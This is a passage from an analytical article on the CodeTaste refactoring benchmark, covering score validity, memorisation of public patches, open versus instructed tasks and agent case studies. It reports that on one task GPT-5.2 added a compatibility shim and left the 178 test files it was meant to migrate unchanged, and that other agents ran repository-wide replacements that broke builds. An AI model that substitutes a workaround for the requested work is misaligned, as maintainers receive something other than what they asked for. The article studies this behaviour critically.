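2. The rules capture what made it better.
3. The agent's result satisfies most of the rules and passes the tests.
4. Therefore the agent's result made the code better.

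People usually want to conclude more from a score than how closely the agent's change matches the developer's. A high score is evidence of good judgement only if the agent worked out the change from the code rather than remembering it from training. A low score shows that a refactoring is bad only if no very different change would have been as good.

Three common objections to CodeTaste concern different parts of this argument. If the human change was mediocre, premise 1 is false and the argument fails. If the agent had memorised the change, the conclusion about the code still holds, because the structure is good regardless of its source, but the conclusion about the agent's judgement doesn't. If the human change was one of many good ones, high scores are as informative as before, but low scores become hard to interpret.

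#### Was the human change any good?

CodeTaste's selection process gives some indirect support to premise 1. Many of the changes come from merged pull requests, so a maintainer thought them worth merging, and a developer who edits 90 files usually has a reason. But nobody checked whether the code improved. The scoring model's instructions specify "true, useful" refactorings, but none of its scores measures usefulness.

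Studies of ordinary refactoring commits give mixed results. *Evaluation of Software Quality Through Refactoring Commit-Impact Analysis* (2026) counted code smells before and after refactoring commits in four open-source projects and found that the count sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Code Duplication-aware Refactoring Practices* (2025) describes earlier research in which 42% of refactorings touched smelly code but only 7% removed the smell.

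The 7% is less damning than it sounds, because smell detectors are crude and developers may have goals that the detectors don't measure. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Code Duplication-aware Refactoring Practices* also cites an analysis of 1,282 commit messages in which developers said they had improved quality, and standard metrics sometimes missed the improvement. Another study it reviews found that a single refactoring could make quality worse, while refactorings applied in blocks could improve it significantly. CodeTaste's tasks are large blocks of related edits, so they may be better than the typical refactoring commit. Premise 1 is probably true of most of these tasks, but it is still an assumption for any given task.

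Premise 2 can be false even when the human change was excellent. The rules record what changed in the code, but the reason for the change may not appear there. The rules are also yes-or-no checks, so an agent can pass all of them without finishing the job.

#### Could the agent have remembered it?

The human changes in CodeTaste are public, and the projects include some of the most widely copied code, such as scikit-learn and the Go and Rust programming languages. CodeTaste stops agents from looking up the human solution during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a bug-fixing benchmark with a similar safeguard, notes that blocking lookups does not address what a model memorised during training.

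There is good evidence that models memorise other benchmarks. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts gave models the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and a few fragments of its description, then revealed more of the description round by round, without ever showing them the code. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, producing task-specific details that nobody had given it, and could recall parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a similar finding by OpenAI that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact wording from some tasks.

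Models are unusually likely to have seen SWE-bench Verified in training, so these rates may not carry over to CodeTaste. The low scores on CodeTaste's open track are evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that could reproduce the human change from the project and a short hint would score much higher than 8%.

That reassurance applies to the models that Thillen and colleagues tested, and later models may remember more. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents built whole programs from a specification, and the researchers measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the original public repository. (A token is a small unit of code, such as a name or a bracket.) Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, and 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. If the overlap were only standard code that any programmer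 would write, the other eight models should have produced it too. A model that has memorised more of the reference answers could therefore be mistaken for a better judge of structure.

An agent that doesn't remember the patch still has a strong hint about what the developers chose if it knows the project's current layout. Development continued on most of these projects after the refactoring, and any later release shows how the code ended up.

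One remedy is to write new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* does this with experts who know the codebases, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, and checks them for similarity to 93 public datasets. This is harder for a benchmark whose reference answers are choices developers made during real work. Such a benchmark could use a private company's repositories or changes made after a model's training.

#### Was it one of many good changes?

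The shop example showed that two incompatible layouts can be equally good. How often this happens in practice is unknown, but two recent results are relevant.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring tasks based on real merged changes, and it compares the agents' successful refactorings with the human patches on two measures of similarity. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08 and 0.14, far below what copying would produce. Agents can therefore pass with code that looks very little like the human's, and a line-by-line comparison would have graded these successful refactorings poorly. The low scores are also evidence against memorisation of the patches. They don't show that the agents chose a different design, because different names and a different order of functions would also lower the similarity.

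In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine developers each reviewed 20 code samples in their original form and in three refactored versions. The refactorings were small, moving part of a long function into its own function. The average kappa between pairs of developers was about 0.30, which is only fair agreement, but ratings for the same model and question typically varied by only 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Kappa can be low when most ratings cluster around the same value, even if raters seldom differ by much. The developers seem to have had similar overall opinions of the refactorings but limited agreement about which samples were better than others, and choosing between possible changes depends on that kind of agreement.

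### The AWS command-line tool

The AWS command-line tool task is a good test of the argument because the human change had a clear purpose. The project's tests used the third-party mocking library `mock`. Python now includes the same library as `unittest.mock`. Fedora's *Deprecate python-mock* (2021) explains that the separate package is only a copy for older versions of Python, and tells the Linux distribution's package maintainers to move to the built-in version. A project that does so has one less outside package to install and update, so premise 1 is true of this task.

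There are at least three ways to write the new import in a test file.

```python
from unittest import mock             # directly from Python
from awscli.testutils import mock     # through the project's test tools
from tests import mock                # through the project's test folder
```

The open request was "Update test mocking dependencies". The human developer used the second and third forms, while Sonnet 4.5, working without a plan, used the first.

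GPT-5.2 took a shortcut by using a *compatibility shim*, a small piece of code that makes an old interface work on top of a new one. It added a file that redirects the old statement `import mock` to Python's built-in library, and it left all 178 test files unchanged.

| Agent and setting | Test files | IFR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, open request, no plan | None migrated; shim added | 3.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5, open request, no plan | 144 of 178 migrated, first form | 15.6% |
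| GPT-5.2, open request, wrote a plan first | Edits similar to the human's | 60.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, open request, wrote a plan first | Edits similar to the human's | 81.3% |
| Both agents, detailed instructions | Migrated, second form | 81.3% |

These percentages fit a task with 64 rules, of which Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 10 without a plan and GPT-5.2 satisfied 2. In the preprint, their scores were 14.3% and 2.9%, which fit the same counts out of 70 rules. The filter for arbitrary rules therefore seems to have removed six rules from this task but kept the import convention.

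Thillen and colleagues consider the penalty for the import convention harsh, but they also note that Sonnet 4.5's patch was incomplete. The score doesn't show how much of the penalty was for the convention and how much was for the 34 unfinished files, since one leftover import can be enough to fail a reductive rule.

Other developers have made the same choice that lowered Sonnet 4.5's score so much. When a project at OpenStack, which makes cloud-computing software, dropped the `mock` package, its developers replaced every `import mock` with `from unittest import mock`. That edit would have failed many of CodeTaste's rules here.

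However, the AWS tool's convention lets the project change its mocking library again in one central place, without editing the test files. An agent might also have noticed the pattern by looking at how the test files import their other tools. Debian's copy of one of these files, *test_utils.py*, imports `mock` from `awscli.testutils` on the same line as two other testing aids. It is therefore reasonable to prefer the second form to the first.

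Treating the second and third forms differently is much harder to defend. Both go through the project's own modules, and the human developer used both. Yet agents with detailed instructions still failed about 19% of the rules because they wrote `awscli.testutils` where the human had written `tests`.

Thillen and colleagues say that GPT-5.2's score accurately reflects an agent that bypassed the refactoring. This is partly fair, because anyone who reads `import mock` in those files will think they use the old package, and the shim is one more thing to maintain. But if the aim was to get rid of the outside package, the shim achieves it. Sonnet 4.5's result may not, because if the 34 remaining files still import the old package, the project has to keep installing it. A maintainer could reasonably prefer either result, depending on whether removing the package or cleaning up the files was more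 urgent.

A high agreement score is therefore fairly good evidence of quality. A result that scores 81.3% does what the human change did, in nearly the same way, and has the same benefits. Low scores are not a reliable guide to quality, since two patches with opposite strengths both score under 16%, and the OpenStack approach would score poorly even if an agent carried it out perfectly.

### The score as a preference signal

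Thillen and colleagues say that CodeTaste measures whether agents find the refactorings that developers "actually chose", and they don't present a match with the human change as proof of quality. They propose the alignment score as an evaluation target and a potential *preference signal*, a measure of people's preferences for use in training a model.

Proponents of using a human developer's change as the reference answer argue that agents produce working code that becomes harder to maintain over time, and that human refactorings record how experienced developers deal with this. They also observe that more capable models agree with the human choices more often, and think this suggests that general training already teaches some of these preferences.

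That observation is weaker than it sounds. Thillen and colleagues ran significance tests on five models, and on open tasks without planning, the only reliable difference in alignment was that GPT-5.2 beat Qwen3, a small open-source model. Alignment also depends on passing the tests, so a model can score higher by breaking less code. On IFR alone, the only reliable difference in that setting was between Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3. The differences were larger when the agents wrote a plan first, with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Sonnet 4.5 all beating the other two models on alignment.

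A preference signal for training can be less accurate than a grade. It only needs to favour the better of two results more often than the worse one, and mistakes on single tasks matter less if they point in different directions. The 87 repositories have different conventions, so a model can't raise its score much by learning one project's conventions, but it could by learning to check how each project does things. The penalty on the AWS task would then be useful for training, even though it is too large as a judgement of that one patch.

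Some mistakes will be systematic, though. If developers of popular open-source projects share a habit that doesn't improve their code, a model trained on their commits will learn the habit too. The training signal also provides no guidance where an agent most needs it. On the Bytebase routing task, two quite different attempts both satisfied 0% of the rules, so their scores provide no basis for favoring one over the other in training.

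## Instructed tasks and open tasks

An agent that scores 0% on the Bytebase routing task may have been unable to carry out the human developer's refactoring, or may never have thought of it. CodeTaste separates the two cases by setting every task twice. On the *instructed track*, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring and has to carry it out. On the *open track*, it gets only a focus area, such as "Refactor routing system", and also has to choose what to change.

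Everything else is the same on both tracks, including the repository, the tests and the static analysis rules. Thillen and colleagues always tell the agent to complete the whole task, edit the code directly and not ask for clarification, and they stop any run that costs more than $11. When an agent does well on the instructed track and badly on the open one, the difference therefore comes from the information in the detailed description.

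### Two prompts for one refactoring

The detailed prompts average 1,921 characters, or roughly 300 words, against 38 characters for the open ones.

Sonnet 4.5 writes each detailed prompt in the style of a GitHub issue, with a title, a summary and reasons for the change. The prompt for the Boa task, titled "Refactor registers to use the stack", instructs the agent to delete the separate `Registers` structure and keep its values in the new `Stack` type, to avoid duplicated storage. (Registers are slots that hold the values the engine is working on.) Sonnet then writes the open prompt from the detailed prompt alone, removing the details an agent could act on until only the general area is left.

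The short prompt comes from the long one, so it is always a correct summary of the human change, but many other changes could fit the same summary. For example, "Refactor routing system" is a fair description of adding `_ROUTE_` to the names of some constants, but few people given that request would think of doing that.

### Scores on the two tracks

The figures below come from the ICML 2026 version of CodeTaste and differ slightly from those in the March 2026 preprint. Each score is an average over 100 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval. "Tests pass" is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch met the benchmark's test threshold.

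| Instructed track | Alignment | IFR | Tests pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% ± 8.2 | 89.0% ± 3.3 | 76% ± 8.5 | 48.4% ± 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% ± 8.8 | 70.4% ± 7.0 | 47% ± 10.0 | 50.2% ± 5.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% ± 8.2 | 67.0% ± 6.1 | 43% ± 9.9 | 50.1% ± 5.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% ± 7.8 | 62.8% ± 6.2 | 49% ± 10.0 | 52.8% ± 5.6 |
| Qwen3 | 10.7% ± 4.7 | 36.4% ± 5.6 | 30% ± 9.1 | 47.3% ± 6.4 |

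| Open track, no plan | Alignment | IFR | Tests pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% ± 4.0 | 10.6% ± 4.5 | 87% ± 6.7 | 16.7% ± 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 7.2% ± 4.1 | 9.7% ± 4.6 | 79% ± 8.1 | 15.8% ± 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7.0% ± 4.0 | 11.1% ± 4.7 | 71% ± 9.0 | 16.3% ± 5.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% ± 3.6 | 12.0% ± 4.7 | 66% ± 9.4 | 13.7% ± 4.4 |
| Qwen3 | 2.0% ± 2.3 | 6.5% ± 3.5 | 58% ± 9.8 | 7.7% ± 3.7 |

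These five models date from 2025 and early 2026. Thillen and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only these models on 21 November 2026.

On the instructed track, GPT-5.2 is well ahead, mostly because it breaks fewer programs. Sonnet 4.5 satisfies two-thirds of the rules, but it fails the tests on more than half of the tasks, so its alignment score is less than half of GPT-5.2's. In the case studies, Thillen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made many small, targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the repository. Sonnet also ran the tests more often, so test frequency doesn't explain GPT-5.2's lead. GPT-5.2 cost an average of $5.17 per task, compared with $3.46 for Sonnet. It reached the $11 limit on 14 tasks, so it might score higher with a larger budget.

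On the open track, the top four agents score within two points of each other. The only statistically significant difference in alignment is between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, so the order of the others means little.

Every agent passes the tests more often on the open track than on the instructed one. For four of the five, this is probably because they change less code. GPT-5.2, for example, edits an average of 632 lines on the open track, compared with 1,978 on the instructed one. The exception, Qwen3, edits slightly more lines on the open track, mostly by deleting them. The drop from 69.6% to 7.9% therefore comes from the share of rules that GPT-5.2 satisfies, which falls from 89.0% to 10.6%, and not from broken programs. Its precision almost exactly matches the human developers' 48.5% on the instructed track but falls to 16.7% on the open track, so most of its edits there are unrelated to the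 human refactoring.

### Planning before editing

The open-track scores above are for CodeTaste's *direct* mode, in which the agent starts editing straight away. In *plan* mode, the agent first explores the code and writes a concrete plan, and is told to make all the design choices itself. A second run then implements the plan. In *oracle multiplan* mode, the agent writes five different plans. A model judge, called an oracle because it has access to the answer, picks the plan closest to the detailed description of the human refactoring, and a second run implements that plan.

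| Alignment on the open track | Direct | Plan first | Five plans, oracle picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% ± 4.0 | 15.1% ± 5.6 | 20.6% ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 7.2% ± 4.1 | 9.8% ± 4.4 | 4.2% ± 2.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% ± 3.6 | 10.7% ± 4.8 | 10.1% ± 4.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7.0% ± 4.0 | 3.4% ± 2.6 | 7.4% ± 4.0 |
| Qwen3 | 2.0% ± 2.3 | 2.1% ± 2.2 | 2.2% ± 2.3 |

Writing a plan nearly doubles GPT-5.2's score, even though the agent gets no more information about what the human developer did. So at least some of the shortfall in direct mode isn't due to missing information.

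Planning seems to help mainly by making agents change more code. When GPT-5.2 plans, its patches grow from 632 lines to 1,672, but its precision stays about the same, at 15.0%, so each line is about as likely to match the human refactoring as before. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Sonnet 4.5 also more than double the size of their patches and satisfy more of the rules. MiniMax M2.7's patches stay the same size when it plans, and its IFR doesn't improve. This is consistent with the case studies, in which agents tended to make minimal changes unless they had to plan first. Larger patches are an improvement if the agent would otherwise leave the refactoring unfinished, but they don't show that it chooses better changes.

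Larger patches also break more programs. Sonnet 4.5 has the highest IFR of any agent in plan mode, at 21.1%, but passes the tests on only 57% of tasks.

#### What the oracle adds

GPT-5.2's 20.6% doesn't measure how well an agent performs alone. Suppose an agent can think of five equally good layouts for the online shop, and the human developer picked one of them at random. An agent that commits to one layout will match the developer's choice a fifth of the time. If it writes a plan for each and an oracle chooses among them, it will match every time, even though its judgement is no better.

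With the oracle, GPT-5.2 scores 20.6%, which suggests that on most tasks none of its five plans was close to the human refactoring, or that the closest one was too loose to lead to the same code. A score near its instructed 69.6% would have meant that the agent usually thinks of the human refactoring but fails to select it. GPT-5.2's precision rises a little, to 19.8%, and its patches are slightly smaller than in plan mode, so its gain seems to come from a better choice of refactoring.

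This mode also resembles a realistic situation, in which a user who has one change in mind but hasn't described it could read five plans and pick the closest. The user would then act as the oracle, though probably with a less complete idea of the answer than the judge has.

Sonnet 4.5 does not improve with the oracle. Its alignment falls from 10.7% to 10.1%, well within the margin of error, and its IFR falls from 21.1% to 17.3%. Only one of five distinct plans can be the model's best guess, and Thillen and colleagues suggest that asking for several different refactorings may push the model towards ideas further from what human developers choose.

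GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's alignment falls further, from 9.8% to 4.2%, although it satisfies nearly as many rules as before. Since alignment is zero when the tests fail, the model must have broken the tests more often on the tasks where it followed the human change. The judge can't prevent this, because it chooses a plan before any code is written. For the same reason, the oracle score isn't an upper limit on what the agent could do with five plans. Finding that limit would require implementing all five and keeping the best result.

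### Earlier experiments with less detailed requests

Researchers had varied the detail of refactoring requests before CodeTaste. In *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 180 refactorings that developers had made in 20 Java projects, with 20 of each of nine kinds, such as renaming a method or splitting a class. They took each developer's finished file and undid only the refactoring by hand, so the file contained a refactoring opportunity that a developer had taken. They then gave a model the file with increasingly specific prompts. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

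| What the prompt contained | Developers' refactorings found |
|---|---|
| The file and a general request to look for refactorings | 28 of 180 (15.6%) |
| The kind of refactoring as well | 94 (52.2%) |
| The specific reason for it as well, with an example | 120 (66.7%) |
| A smaller part of the file to search as well | 156 (86.7%) |

Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro found 7 with the first prompt and 38 with the second.

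The 15.6% in the first row measures how often GPT-4 picked the same improvement as a particular developer, in files that had room for several. On its own, it doesn't show that models are bad at spotting what needs refactoring. Liu and colleagues also looked at what the models proposed instead. In a sample of 54 responses to the general request, they found 112 suggestions and judged 86 of them (77%) beneficial, so the models were mostly finding other improvements.

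Some of the rise in the second row may be because GPT-4 attempted more refactorings. When the prompt named a kind of refactoring, GPT-4 carried out 731 refactorings of the requested kinds across the 180 files, and evaluators judged 230 of them unnecessary.

Liu and colleagues also ran a version corresponding to CodeTaste's instructed track, with prompts that named both the code to refactor and the kind of refactoring. Three experienced developers rated 112 of GPT-4's 176 solutions at least as good as the original developer's, but only 48 were identical to the original. So even when the request leaves very little open, most good solutions differ from the original, often only in the choice of a name.

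#### RefactorBench

For *RefactorBench*, Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 refactoring tasks for nine Python projects and gave each task three versions of its instruction. One *base instruction* reads "Encapsulate the parameters in gunzip into a new class called GunzipParams", followed by a request for matching updates throughout the repository. A language model rewrote each base instruction into a vaguer "lazy" version and a longer "descriptive" one that names the files to edit. The lazy versions average 16 words, the base 21 and the descriptive 69.

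An agent using GPT-4 solved 12% of the tasks with lazy instructions, 22% with base instructions (18% according to another passage in the paper) and 27% with descriptive ones. A human developer with the base instructions and five minutes per task solved 87%.

The lazy version is less open than CodeTaste's open track. Gautam and colleagues asked a model to make the instructions less specific without changing what the task does, so each instruction still calls for one particular refactoring, and the agent mostly has to work out where and how to apply it. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly varies how much the agent is told. One of its two settings gives only the files and the type of smell, and the other also names the classes and methods involved.

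A vague instruction can also be unfair if the tests are still specific. The tests for the `gunzip` task require a class called `GunzipParams`. If the lazy version of an instruction leaves out a name like this, the agent has to guess it, and a perfectly good class called `GunzipOptions` will fail.

Newer models solve many more of these tasks but still depend on how detailed the instructions are. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, September 2026) reran RefactorBench with qwen3.6-flash, a mid-tier model. The success rate fell from 73% with descriptive instructions to 64% with base instructions and 48% with lazy ones. Adding a tool that searches the repository for relevant code raised these figures to 86%, 74% and 56%. However, the gap between descriptive and lazy instructions grew from 25 points to 30, so better access to the code did not make up for missing detail in the request.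 The study tested no frontier models and ran each configuration only once, so small differences between these figures may be noise.

### What the gap measures

GPT-5.2's alignment score is 62 points lower on CodeTaste's open track than on its instructed track. The model could have misjudged what the code needed, lacked information that only the developers had, or made a different choice that was just as good. The explanation probably varies by task, and it can't be determined from the score.

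#### Poor judgement

Some failures are clearly errors of judgement. One of the refactorings that Liu and colleagues studied comes from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. It had a constant called `MAX_CAPACITY`, which the code used like this:

```java
capacity = Math.max(capacity, MAX_CAPACITY);
```

The line picks the larger of the two values, so the capacity can never be lower than the constant. The constant is therefore a minimum, and a developer renamed it `MIN_CAPACITY`. GPT-4 missed the problem even with the most specific prompt. It called the old name a clear one for the maximum capacity, although the code contained all the information needed to see that the name was wrong.

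Thillen and colleagues list four ways in which agents fail on the open track. Two are faults regardless of what the human developer did. Some agents focus on something obvious and ignore the rest of the request. For example, one agent corrected misspelled class names when asked to improve internal organisation. Others run destructive commands that leave the code broken. The third failure, using a workaround, is more debatable, as with the shim in the AWS task. The fourth is working on a different part of the system from the human developer, which is a failure only if the request or the code gave the agent a reason to work on the same part.

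#### Missing information

The Bytebase task is the clearest case of missing information, since both agents failed every rule until they had a detailed description of which constants to rename and how. With that description, Sonnet 4.5 changed 43 files, eight fewer than the human developer, and GPT-5.2 changed 87 before it ran out of budget.

Missing names, however, explain little of the gap. GPT-5.2's score on additive rules, which can require a new name, falls from 89.6% to 9.7% between the tracks. Its score on reductive rules, which usually require only that something old be removed, falls about as much, from 88.7% to 10.3%.

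#### A different valid choice

Nobody has measured how many of the agents' open-track results are good refactorings that differ from the human one. The 77% that Liu and colleagues found suggests the number could be large, but it comes from small suggestions within single files, and a worthwhile change to one function is much easier to find than a worthwhile reorganisation of 90 files.

A human baseline would make scores on CodeTaste's open track much easier to interpret, but the benchmark doesn't have one. RefactorBench does, and its developer scored 87%, which shows that the base instructions gave a competent programmer enough information to satisfy most of the tests. Suppose experienced developers who had never seen the original changes received CodeTaste's 38-character requests and reached an alignment of 15%. GPT-5.2 with a plan would then match the original developers about as often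 as other humans do, and its low score would be weak evidence about its judgement. If the developers reached 60%, most of the gap would be a real deficit.

### How open is an open task?

The gqlgen task is in the open track, but its request was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase". This left agents very little to decide, because the code had one outdated construction with an obvious replacement. In direct mode, Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 93% of the rules and GPT-5.2 satisfied all of them.

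The AWS task is more open. Its request, "Update test mocking dependencies", gives a fairly clear goal but no method. Writing a plan first let both agents recover most of the human change on this task, but it made no difference on Bytebase.

The length of a request is a poor guide to how open it is. The gqlgen request has 47 characters and the AWS request has 32, but they differ in openness mostly because of the state of the code. If gqlgen had used three outdated constructions instead of one, the same request would have left the agents with more to decide.

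The confidence interval around GPT-5.2's average of 7.9% implies that its scores vary widely from task to task, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. An agent that scored 60% on 13 tasks and 0% on the other 87 would have almost exactly the same average and standard deviation. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but it must also have many scores near zero and a few high ones. An agent's average may therefore depend heavily on how many tasks like gqlgen the benchmark includes. Adding ten more of them could double the average without any change in the agent.

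Benchmark designers could group open tasks by how far the request and the code determine the answer, and report a score for each group. To sort the tasks, they could give each request to several developers independently and see how often the developers choose the same refactoring. Using several models instead would be cheaper, but models with similar training may choose the same refactoring because of that training, even when the task leaves the choice open.

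## Superficial edits and meaningful restructuring

An open-ended request can have many good answers, but an agent can also respond with edits that hardly anyone would have had in mind. When Thillen and colleagues asked two agents to "Improve internal organization and naming" in a Java project, both corrected spelling mistakes in class names. Researchers call such edits superficial or cosmetic, often without saying whether they mean small, easy or useless.

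An edit is *superficial* if it leaves module boundaries, dependencies and the division of responsibilities unchanged, and *structural* if it changes any of them. A module is any unit of code that programmers treat as a whole, such as a function, a class or a package of files. A module depends on another if it needs that other module to work, usually because it calls or imports it. A module's responsibility is the job it does for the rest of the program.

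Moving the discount rule from two functions into `discounted_total` is structural, because one function now does a job that two did before. Renaming `prices` to `item_prices` is superficial. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how long an edit is, how hard it was to make or whether it helped. For example, sorting the online shop's nine files alphabetically into three folders would be structural, even though it would make the code harder to work on.

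### Hard cases for the definition

A structural edit can be a single line. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) counts *cyclic dependencies*, in which packages depend on each other in a circle, making it hard to change or test one without the others. Suppose a shop's basket rules look up prices in the catalogue rules, and the catalogue rules import the largest permitted order from the basket rules. The basket file itself gets that number from a settings file. Changing one line so that the catalogue file also gets it from there would remove the cycle.

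```python
# catalogue_rules.py, before
from basket_rules import MAX_QUANTITY

# catalogue_rules.py, after
from settings import MAX_QUANTITY
```

The number is the same, but the catalogue no longer depends on the basket and the circle has gone.

A very large edit can be superficial. When GPT-5.2 replaced `interface{}` with `any` in gqlgen, it edited 231 files and left every function and import where it was. But repetitive edits aren't always superficial. The developer of the AWS command-line tool changed imports across 178 test files in much the same way, and the tests stopped depending on an outside package.

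Renaming is the most awkward case for this definition. Changing Hadoop's misleading `MAX_CAPACITY` to `MIN_CAPACITY` is superficial, but it is worth more than many restructurings. Suppose a class called `OrderValidator` also saves orders to the database, and a programmer renames it `OrderProcessor`. The edit is superficial because the class still has two jobs. But the new name may affect where people put code later, which could change the division of responsibilities. The definition can't account for this without a guess about what people will do.

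"Superficial" describes an edit, and it is a criticism only if the request requires a structural change, as "Improve internal organization" does.

### What the agents did to Mockito

Mockito is a Java library that creates stand-in objects for tests. In the version used for the CodeTaste task, its internal code was in one flat package. The human developer split it into five sub-packages, for creation, invocation, state, stubbing and verification. The developer also renamed several core classes and methods, changing `VerifyingMode` to `OngoingVerifyingMode` and `andThrows` to `andThrow`. Including the updated references, the change was about 2,000 lines.

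The table gives the share of the static analysis rules that each agent satisfied.

| Setting | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open request, direct | 0.98% | 0.0% |
| Open request, plan first | 0.0% | 0.98% |
| Open request, five plans, oracle picks | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| Detailed instructions | 99% | 100% |

These percentages fit a task with 102 rules, so 0.98% would be a single rule. Thillen and colleagues attribute both 0.98% scores to coincidence. Sonnet 4.5 removed a file called `IAnswer` while dropping the "I" prefix from interface names, and GPT-5.2 happened to rename one of the right fields.

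In direct mode, both agents corrected the misspelled class names and ran the tests. GPT-5.2 kept the old names working through deprecated wrappers, which protects anyone outside the project who still uses them. It also tidied some parameter names and an import. Neither agent moved anything between packages. Naming was half of the request, so the corrections were reasonable, but they did not improve the code's organisation.

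Writing a plan first made no real difference. Both agents planned more name corrections, and Sonnet 4.5 also left duplicate test classes behind.

The results changed when the oracle could choose among five plans. GPT-5.2 created all five of the human developer's sub-packages, updated imports in more than 60 files and produced code that built. But it satisfied only 23 of the 102 rules, partly because it left out the renames. The oracle only selected among finished plans, so GPT-5.2 came up with the reorganisation itself, though it may have remembered the layout from a later release of Mockito.

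Sonnet 4.5 chose a plan that mixed several aims. It created one of the five sub-packages, added a `StateManager` interface that Thillen and colleagues consider unnecessary, and left a half-finished change that stopped the project from building. Although this edit was structural, the spelling corrections would have served a maintainer better.

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule and the project built successfully. Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 99% of them but broke the build by running search-and-replace commands on every Java file in the test folder.

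### Four kinds of failure

Only one of the four open-track failures that Thillen and colleagues list is superficial by definition.

| Failure | Example | Did the structure change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixating on something conspicuous | Correcting typos in Mockito | No |
| Using a workaround | The compatibility shim in the AWS tool | Partly |
| Running destructive replacements across the repository | Leaving code that no longer builds | Sometimes |
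| Working on a different part of the system | Restructuring Bytebase's server instead of its browser code | Often |

The AWS shim is harder to classify because it changes a dependency but leaves the test files unchanged. Destructive replacement is a failure of execution that can spoil a trivial rename or an ambitious reorganisation. Sonnet 4.5 made this error on Mockito even when told exactly what to change.

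An agent may thoroughly restructure a different part of the system. On the Bytebase task, Sonnet 4.5 moved shared request-handling code on the server into separate components and introduced a registry of services. These changes were clearly structural, but they scored 0%, the same as GPT-5.2's typo corrections on Mockito.

One patch can combine several of these faults. Thillen and colleagues looked at a sample of patches from these two agents but give no counts, so their list doesn't show how common each fault is.

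### Refactoring in real projects

Agents may behave differently on benchmark tasks than in ordinary work. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Java changes that coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. The preprint covered 15,451 refactorings. The 2026 journal version, which the figures below come from, covers 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits from 1,613 projects. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, so the results mostly describe one agent.

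The tool RefactoringMiner compared the code before and after each commit and identified 103 types of refactoring. Of the commits, 26.1% had both a stated intention to refactor and at least one detected refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues sorted the 32,611 refactorings in these commits into three levels and compared them with earlier figures for human developers.

| Level | What changes | Agents | Humans |
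|---|---|---|---|
| High | Only the signatures of classes, methods or fields | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | Signatures and the code inside | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Only the code inside | 27.6% | 24.4% |

Later papers cite this study as evidence that superficial edits dominate agents' refactoring. The current figures don't support that well, because agents and humans differ by about three percentage points at most. The levels also don't separate superficial from structural edits. Renaming a method counts as high-level because it changes a signature, while moving half of a long method into a new one is only medium-level.

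Renaming variables, parameters, fields and methods makes up 22.1% of the agents' refactorings. It makes up at most 15% of the humans', judging by the most frequent types that Horikawa and colleagues list. Moving a class to another package or file is a structural change, and it makes up 5.3% of the agents' refactorings. However, only 136 of the 3,907 refactoring commits moved any class, and five of those commits account for almost a third of the moves.

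Agents and humans differ more in their stated motives. GPT-4.1-mini classified the purpose of each agent commit from its message, the pull request's title and the detected refactorings. Maintainability was the main motive in 52.5% of the agents' commits, against 11.7% for humans. Removing duplication accounted for 1.1% against 13.7%, and reuse for 4.6% against 12.9%. These gaps fit the idea that agents mostly tidy up and rarely reorganise. However, the human figures come from research on Microsoft developers, who could explain their reasons, whereas "maintainability" is easy to write in a commit message. Human annotators also found maintainability hard to separate from other motives.

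Agents' refactoring had little measurable effect on structure. Horikawa and colleagues counted 27 kinds of smell before and after each commit, and the median change was zero for both design smells and smells within the code. The average count fell, so a few commits must have removed many smells. Medium-level refactorings shortened the affected class by a median of about 15 lines, although some of those lines probably moved to another class.

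Human refactorings often fail to remove code smells too, and Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which more than 30% of them introduced new smells.

Larsen and Moghaddam studied whole projects over a longer period, comparing 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of having done so, for up to six months after adoption. Besides cyclic dependencies, they counted *hub-like dependencies*, where one component has many connections in both directions, *god components*, which do too many jobs, and packages that depend on less stable ones. Adoption increased the amount of code by 12.8% but left the number of these smells essentially unchanged. The agents did all kinds of work in these projects, so the result is only weak evidence about refactoring in particular, but it does suggest that developers did not use them much to fix existing architectural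 problems.

### The case for small edits

A defender of small edits would say these agents behave sensibly. Somebody who writes "improve internal organisation" hasn't clearly authorised a change to 60 files. A reviewer has to check the whole change, and it can conflict with other people's unfinished work. An agent that corrects a few names does no harm, and the maintainer can ask for more.

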